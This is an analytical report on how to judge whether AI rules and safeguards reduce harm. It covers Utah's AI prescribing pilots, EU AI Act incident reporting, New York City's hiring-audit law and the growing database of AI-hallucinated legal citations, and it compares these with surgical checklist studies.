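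Earlier FDA guidance similarly allowed that data collected after release might settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data. It is now trying something close to the exchange in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect real-world data without the usual authorisation before sale. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

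Almost no generative AI devices have been approved, so there is little experience to learn from. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any. Innolitics cites a possible exception, a product from UpDoc that the agency cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol for the decisions.

### Utah's acne patients

Utah went further on 5 October 2026, when it began a pilot in which AI software from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported the pilot that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physicians check less as the number of patients grows.

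| Patients | What the physician does | If every case so far were faultless, the error rate would probably be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 3%, or about one in 34 |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6%, or about one in 168 |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column uses the same 95% calculation as the hospital's 30,000 drafts. A hundred faultless cases would show little more than that the software doesn't make mistakes all the time. If it chose wrongly for one patient in 100, it would still have a 37% chance of completing the first stage without a mistake. About four of the next 400 patients would then receive a wrong prescription before a physician looked at it. An error rate that high would almost certainly show up by the end of the second stage, since the chance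 of no mistakes in all 500 cases would be below 1%.

Five hundred faultless cases would be weak evidence about small groups of patients. Suppose the list included a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, as some acne creams are, and 2% of the patients were pregnant. That would be only ten patients, and even if the software handled all ten correctly, it could still be wrong for about one pregnant patient in four. The count is also reliable only if the reviewing physician catches every mistake, including cases where the software failed to ask an important question. And if Nolla replaced the model after the 300th patient, the first 300 cases would have tested different software.

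Nolla had treated more than 50,000 patients in Europe before entering the US market, according to *Nolla Health Gets $4.5M To Bring AI-Powered Dermatology Care Model to US* (Ostertag, 2025). That record would be evidence of the Utah pilot's safety only if the same software had made the same decisions in Europe without a doctor.

The short list of drugs may protect patients more than the reviews do. It limits the harm a wrong choice can cause, however often the software makes one, and ordinary code can enforce the list. An error rate of 0.6% might be acceptable for acne creams, but with blood thinners, six in every thousand patients would get a wrong prescription for a drug that can kill them.

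An earlier Utah pilot covers drugs with higher stakes. Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for 191 commonly prescribed drugs, including psychiatric medications, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and then a random sample of about 10%, as Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes. Counting each class separately is sensible because success with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. However, 250 faultless renewals in a class rule out only error rates above 1.2%. With a 10% sample, reviewers would on average see one in ten wrong renewals.

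In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The department says that a regulatory mitigation agreement does not mean the state endorses or approves the technology, and describes the pilot as a controlled 12-month test to gather data before any permanent change in the law. Patients who receive prescriptions through the pilot may not understand the difference between a test and an approval.

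### Reporting serious incidents

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The hospital would also have to monitor its tool and report serious problems to the provider and, in some cases, the authorities. The Act doesn't specify how many outputs anyone must check.

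Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for the most serious disruptions. They must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

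For medical devices, the AI Act limits these reports to breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law has its own reporting system. A fatal dose from the hospital's tool would therefore be reported under device law. That law can also cover near misses, incidents that might have led to death or serious harm, which the AI Act's definition leaves out. Near misses are useful to report because they are more common than incidents that cause harm, and a hospital can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

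Both systems miss errors that nobody notices. If a draft omits a warning and the patient has a stroke three weeks later, the doctors treating the stroke may never see the draft, so they would have no reason to suspect the software.

### What incident databases can and can't show

Several public databases collect AI incidents from the news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,705 entries from three of them: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from the AIAAIC repository, and 7,027 from a monitor run by the OECD. The entries cover many kinds of AI and describe actual or potential harm, with links to press reports.

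These databases are useful for finding out what can go wrong. A hospital listing hazards could search them for failures it hadn't considered. But they can't provide a rate of harm, which requires the number of harmful events and the number of uses. They record only events that reached the news, and they don't record uses. Their definitions of an incident also differ, and the same event can appear in more than one of them.

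Comparing products by their incident counts can be misleading. Suppose a database lists ten incidents for a tool used in 1,000 hospitals and two for a tool used in ten hospitals. The second tool has a fifth as many incidents but 20 times as many per hospital. Even the per-hospital comparison would mislead if journalists paid more attention to one company than the other.

Popchanovska and colleagues studied how organisations and others responded to incidents. They took one news article per entry and had a language model extract every action that followed the incident. The model found at least one action in each of 6,902 articles. They then compared the actions with a classification of safety measures that MIT researchers had built from 13 published frameworks.

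The MIT classification covered precautions such as testing, monitoring and documentation, but had no separate categories for much of what the news reported. Popchanovska and colleagues added four: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial remedies, and denial. Together with two smaller additions, these made up 37% to 42% of the classified responses, depending on the database. At least three-quarters of the entries with a classified response included at least one of the new types.

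These shares probably overstate how much of the response is legal or defensive, because lawsuits and public denials make news while engineers usually repair a model in private. The study also used the first article linked to each incident, which may predate any action by the company. A second language model checked 375 extracted statements against the articles and rated 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the others left out a qualification or the source of a claim.

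The study can't show which responses worked, because the researchers did not check whether companies carried out the actions they announced or whether harm fell afterwards. But they argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying the information regulators and courts need to intervene. A guideline could address this by requiring an organisation to plan its response and to name, before anything goes wrong, a person with the authority to switch the system off.

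According to RAPS, members of the FDA's advisory committee suggested in 2024 that companies could review chat transcripts, that errors should be reported to the manufacturer, and that they could be collected in a central database. Such a database would be more useful if each manufacturer also reported how many times people used its product. The hospital already has that number for its own tool. If it also recorded every correction its doctors made and every discharged patient who came back because of a medication problem, it could spot some failures long before they made the news.

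## Do organisations follow the rules, and does harm fall?

A hospital that records its doctors' corrections can learn whether its tool is putting patients at risk. Legislators and regulators need similar evidence about their rules. Suppose a regulator requires doctors to review every AI-written discharge draft. Some hospitals may ignore the requirement. Others may comply only formally, with doctors clicking "approve" without reading. Even doctors who read carefully may miss the errors that injure patients. We therefore need to check separately whether organisations follow a rule, whether it changes people's behaviour, and whether fewer people are harmed. Most research covers compliance, which is the easiest of the three to measure.

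### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, is one of the few AI rules whose results outsiders have measured. It applies to software that scores, ranks or screens people for jobs and promotions, whether or not the software uses a language model. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the software.

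The audit compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues give the example of an employer that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with this law, though it might be breaking others.

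For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The researchers could not conclude that the others had broken the law, because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. They call this "null compliance". An employer might not use such software, or might send its notices by email. It might also have decided that the law didn't cover its software, since the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same product in different ways, and only one would need an audit.

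Gerchick and colleagues later searched for every public audit and had found 116 by November 2024. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had an audit among them. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report, but much of that software may fall outside the law. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers and auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two without a saved copy of the old one.

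The results in an early set of 13 published audit reports look reassuring, with 96% of the impact ratios above 0.8, but employers with poor results have a strong reason not to publish them. An audit that reveals discrimination could help someone sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

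Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and also selects 10 of 50 applicants who didn't state their sex. If those 50 were all women, the software selected 55 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often determine whether the ratio was above or below 0.8.

The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency responsible had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The 17 are unproven, but the difference is too large to attribute to a few borderline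 cases. The agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The agency mainly waited for complaints, although applicants often don't know that software has screened them. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by a technology vendor, reports two complaints in two years. Staff misdirected nine of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's helpline. The agency has since agreed to train staff and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software. Demonstrations would help with null compliance because an inspector could see how much weight the employer gives a score.

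We can't tell from this whether the law has reduced discrimination. Researchers would need to know whom employers hired before and after the law, and compare those hires with hires at similar employers elsewhere. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a report on how algorithmic tools affect employees, but the report may miss many of the people whom hiring software rejects, because they never become employees.

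New York City also has trouble tracking its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out recommendations the Comptroller made in 2023. It had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use and relied on the agencies to report them.

### Companies' pledges and hospitals' answers

Outsiders face a similar difficulty with voluntary pledges. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release and to protect the models' weights, the numbers that training produces. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the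 average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company may protect its weights well but say little about how, partly to avoid helping thieves. Another could score well by publishing a policy that its staff ignore. The scores therefore measure how much outsiders can check. They are still useful, because the hospital has little reason to rely on a pledge nobody can check.

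Surveys can reach organisations that publish nothing. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals, 65% of which used AI or other predictive models. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias. A federal analysis of the following year's survey gave higher figures, about four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias. Hospitals may have tested more, or part of the rise may be due to differences in how the surveys defined testing.

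These figures mostly concern software that predicts events such as a patient's readmission. Such software is easier to test than a language model because the hospital later learns what happened. The hospitals also reported on themselves. A hospital that graded 50 cases could answer "yes" as truthfully as one that graded 30,000, and a "yes" doesn't show whether staff stopped using a model that failed.

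### Does reading a code change decisions?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a professional code influences software developers. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical dilemmas at work. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, and compared their decisions with those of a control group. They found no statistically significant difference.

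The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If each group had 84 people, a comparison on a single yes-or-no question would reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Participants also made hypothetical choices, where doing the right thing required no sacrifice, and many may have chosen well even without the code. The experiment tested only a brief encounter with a document. A code that an employer teaches, discusses and enforces might work better, and the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites supports this.

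Later research suggests that a code of ethics might also change little because people lack the power to act on their concerns. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had raised or kept to themselves. Many already knew that something was wrong, but they couldn't change it or feared for their jobs or visas. A better-written code wouldn't help them much, though a right to stop a release might.

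An organisation can do much of what good practice recommends without changing what a particular person does, as one court case shows. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware ruling of 13 November 2026 about a lawyer whose brief contained invented quotations from real cases. The lawyer's firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. After learning of the error, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. Brinsa reports that the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm. A single case can't show that training fails, because the news doesn't cover employees who checked their citations.

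### Counting false citations

Court filings offer the best public record of language-model errors in high-stakes work, because a judge can check whether a cited case exists. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began compiling decisions in which courts dealt with AI hallucinations. *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so an opponent's accusation alone isn't enough.

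The number of cases in the database has grown quickly. It had 160 by 1 July 2025, according to a headline that Charlotin lists, and 712 that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported more than 1,200 in early April 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) counted 2,203 in October, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 in November.

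| Date | Guidance or penalty | Cases in the database |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A New York judge sanctions two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented | No database yet |
| July 2024 | The American Bar Association issues Opinion 512 | No database yet |
| January 2025 | The Illinois Supreme Court's AI policy takes effect | No database yet |
| June 2025 | The High Court in London warns lawyers of possible prosecution | 160 on 1 July |
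| December 2025 | | 712 |
| March 2026 | A federal court orders an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 | More than 1,200 in early April |
| October 2026 | California and Texas have proposed new duties to verify citations | 2,203 |
| November 2026 | A Delaware court orders the AI subcommittee's chair to pay $2,500 | 2,334 |

Courts also began imposing larger penalties. In May 2025 a Hawaii court fined a lawyer $100 over one invented case, and a Utah court ordered another to give $1,000 to charity, refund the client and pay the other side's legal fees. The Oregon order, which OPB describes as a possible record, came less than a year later. Some penalties remained small, as in the Delaware case.

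The table alone cannot show that nothing worked, because guidance can reduce the share of lawyers who file false citations while the number of known cases rises. Pfefferkorn does note, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, that dozens of cases followed the bar association's opinion and that the problem persisted despite standing orders and training. One family-court lawyer appeared in four cases within 30 days.

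Suppose lawyers file 100,000 briefs written with AI in one year, 1% contain a false citation, and courts mention one in ten of those in writing. The database gains 100 cases. The next year lawyers file 300,000 such briefs, 0.5% contain a false citation, and courts mention one in five of those. The database gains 300 cases, although each brief is only half as likely to contain a false citation. These numbers are invented, but the evidence suggests that both use and detection grew.

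Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter* looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints, the documents that begin lawsuits. In Santa Clara County, California, almost none of the complaints from 2022 appeared to have been drafted with AI's help, but by 2026 more than one in three of those examined did. Ordinary detectors were unreliable, with one flagging from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings, so the researchers calibrated their method on filings with known hallucinations and on older filings.

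Detection improved after Charlotin started this database in April 2025, using referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction to find cases. Judges and opposing lawyers also learned from news stories to look for invented cases. We can't tell how much of the early growth came from more errors and how much from more searching.

### People whom the guidance never reached

Many of the people who file false citations aren't lawyers. Of the US cases that Pfefferkorn downloaded in October 2025, 160 involved people representing themselves and 114 involved lawyers or their staff. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that people without lawyers still accounted for most of the cases worldwide a year later, though more than 800 involved licensed lawyers. The bar association's opinion doesn't apply to people representing themselves, and few of them are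 likely to have read it.

Courts could reach people without lawyers through the instructions they already give them. But Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that these instructions don't mention AI or hallucinations, citing a New Jersey guide from December 2024 as an example. People without lawyers are also less able to check citations, since many court opinions are available only through paid databases.

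The share of plaintiffs without lawyers in US federal civil cases rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% afterwards, according to *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of about 2.8 million filings. *Pro Se Automation*, which left out prisoners' cases, reports a similar rise, from about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, but the rise enlarged the group that professional guidance doesn't cover.

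The tools also changed in ways that guidance could not control. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested eight versions of ChatGPT, each once the free default, on the same 92 drafting prompts. GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations and the best version from mid-2024 invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. Newer versions also cited more cases per document. An equally careless person could therefore have filed several times as many false citations in late 2025 as in mid-2024.

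### Is the number now falling?

Robert reports that the number of cases has recently fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". His explanation fits the Stanford research that Губайловский describes, which found that the newest models almost never invent references.

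The decline is less certain than it looks, because Charlotin adds many decisions months after courts issue them. The database held 712 cases in December 2025. By October 2026 it held 939 cases from before 2026, about a third more, and only a few of the added cases can date from the last days of December. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 also grew by a third, it would reach about 500, more than the first quarter's current total. The first quarter's count has already had longer to grow, so the true trend could be down, flat or slightly up.

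Even a real decline in these cases might not mean that harm had fallen. In 933 of the 2,203 cases that Demir counted, someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. A US appeals court said in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A judge can discover an invented case in a minute, but has to read a real one to find that a brief misstates it. If models stopped inventing cases and misstated real ones more often, the database could record fewer cases while more false statements of law went unnoticed.

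The database also can't show how much harm each error caused. When a judge catches an invented case, the client may lose money and the opponent has wasted time looking for it. The database leaves out invented cases that nobody catches, which may lead a court to decide a dispute on false grounds.

If the decline is real, sanctions may have caused part of it. Sanctions increased while the models improved, so totals alone can't separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues call sanctions "reactive and unevenly applied", which is a reason to expect weak deterrence but doesn't measure it.

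### What data would settle the question

Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 were hallucinations. Screening by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. Court researchers could similarly estimate the rate of hallucinated citations in legal filings by drawing a random sample and checking every citation, whether or not a judge had complained.

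Courts adopt rules on different dates, so researchers could compare the rate of false citations before and after a court adopts a rule with the rate over the same months in courts that had no rule. They should also separate lawyers from people representing themselves. If a bar association's guidance worked, false citations should fall faster among the lawyers it covers, while a better model should help both groups. The two groups may use different tools, so the study would also need to record those where possible.

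Such a study is feasible. If 2% of lawyers' filings contained an invented case and a rule cut that to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 filings from before the rule and 2,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The comparison with other courts would require more filings. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a tool that can do the first check by matching citations against more than 18 million in its collection. The tool can't tell whether a case supports the argument, and some real cases are missing from public databases. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best AI checker reliably found nonexistent cases but did worse on subtler errors. Its overall scores imply that roughly three in five of its warnings were false alarms, so a person would have to check each warning.

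### Rules that did reduce harm

A simple rule can make surgery much safer, but it can also easily lose its effect. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a checklist with 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths fell by nearly half after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted it. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. Haugen and colleagues (2015) later tested the checklist at two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical specialties adopted it one at a time in random order, and found that complications fell sharply.

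Ontario's government then tried to spread the benefit by requiring hospitals, from July 2010, to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted the checklist.

| Study | How hospitals adopted the checklist | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
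|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Local teams introduced it with the researchers' help | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11.0% and 7.0% |
| Haugen and colleagues | Specialties introduced it in random order, with training | 1.6% and 1.0% (could be chance) | 19.9% and 11.5% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Hospitals had to report their use of it publicly | 0.71% and 0.65% (could be chance) | 3.86% and 3.82% (could be chance) |

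The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The data are compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth, but they rule out anything like the halving in the first study. Three months may have been too short for teams to learn a new routine. Ontario's patients also died or had complications less often to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

Reported checklist use can differ greatly from what staff do. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital that recorded full compliance with its checklist. On average, teams carried out only about four of the 13 required checks. If Ontario's hospitals were similar, their public reports showed how often staff filled in the form rather than how often they did the checks. If doctors must confirm that they have reviewed each AI-written note, their confirmations could likewise overstate how much they review.

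A voluntary programme in South Carolina had better results. It gave hospitals training and coaching, and helped surgical teams adapt the checklist. Haynes and colleagues (2017) found that the death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, while it rose from 3.50% to 3.71% in the others. The hospitals that completed it may have been better managed from the start, so the programme probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

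Michigan's intensive care units achieved an even larger change with a short list of steps for inserting a catheter into a large vein, such as washing hands and cleaning the skin with a particular antiseptic. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported that bloodstream infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. This study had no control group either, but the units counted infections throughout, showed staff the results, and let nurses stop a doctor who skipped a step.

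AI offers a comparable case, though the pressure came from publicity, not law. In 2018 researchers published the error rates of commercial programs that identified a person's sex from a photograph, and named the three companies that made them. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested new versions about a year later and found that the companies had cut their error rates for this group by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies not named in 2018 had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group. The difference suggests that publicity helped, though only five companies were involved and the unnamed ones may have differed in other ways.

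In the successful cases, people measured the result they wanted to change, such as infections or misidentified faces, and those who could fix the problem saw the figures. By contrast, New York counts how many audits are posted, and Ontario counted how many checklists were completed. The successful hospital programmes also asked staff to take specific actions and helped them do so. These conditions don't guarantee success, and hospitals that fail to improve may be less likely to publish their results.

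The hospital with the drafting tool could use the same approach to test its rule that doctors review every draft. It could introduce a new review procedure on one ward after another, in random order. Because injuries would be too rare to show a difference, it could plant errors in the drafts, such as missing warnings, and compare the share that doctors catch under each procedure. If doctors caught 60% of missing warnings under the old procedure and 80% under the new one, about 80 planted errors for each procedure would probably be enough to show the improvement.
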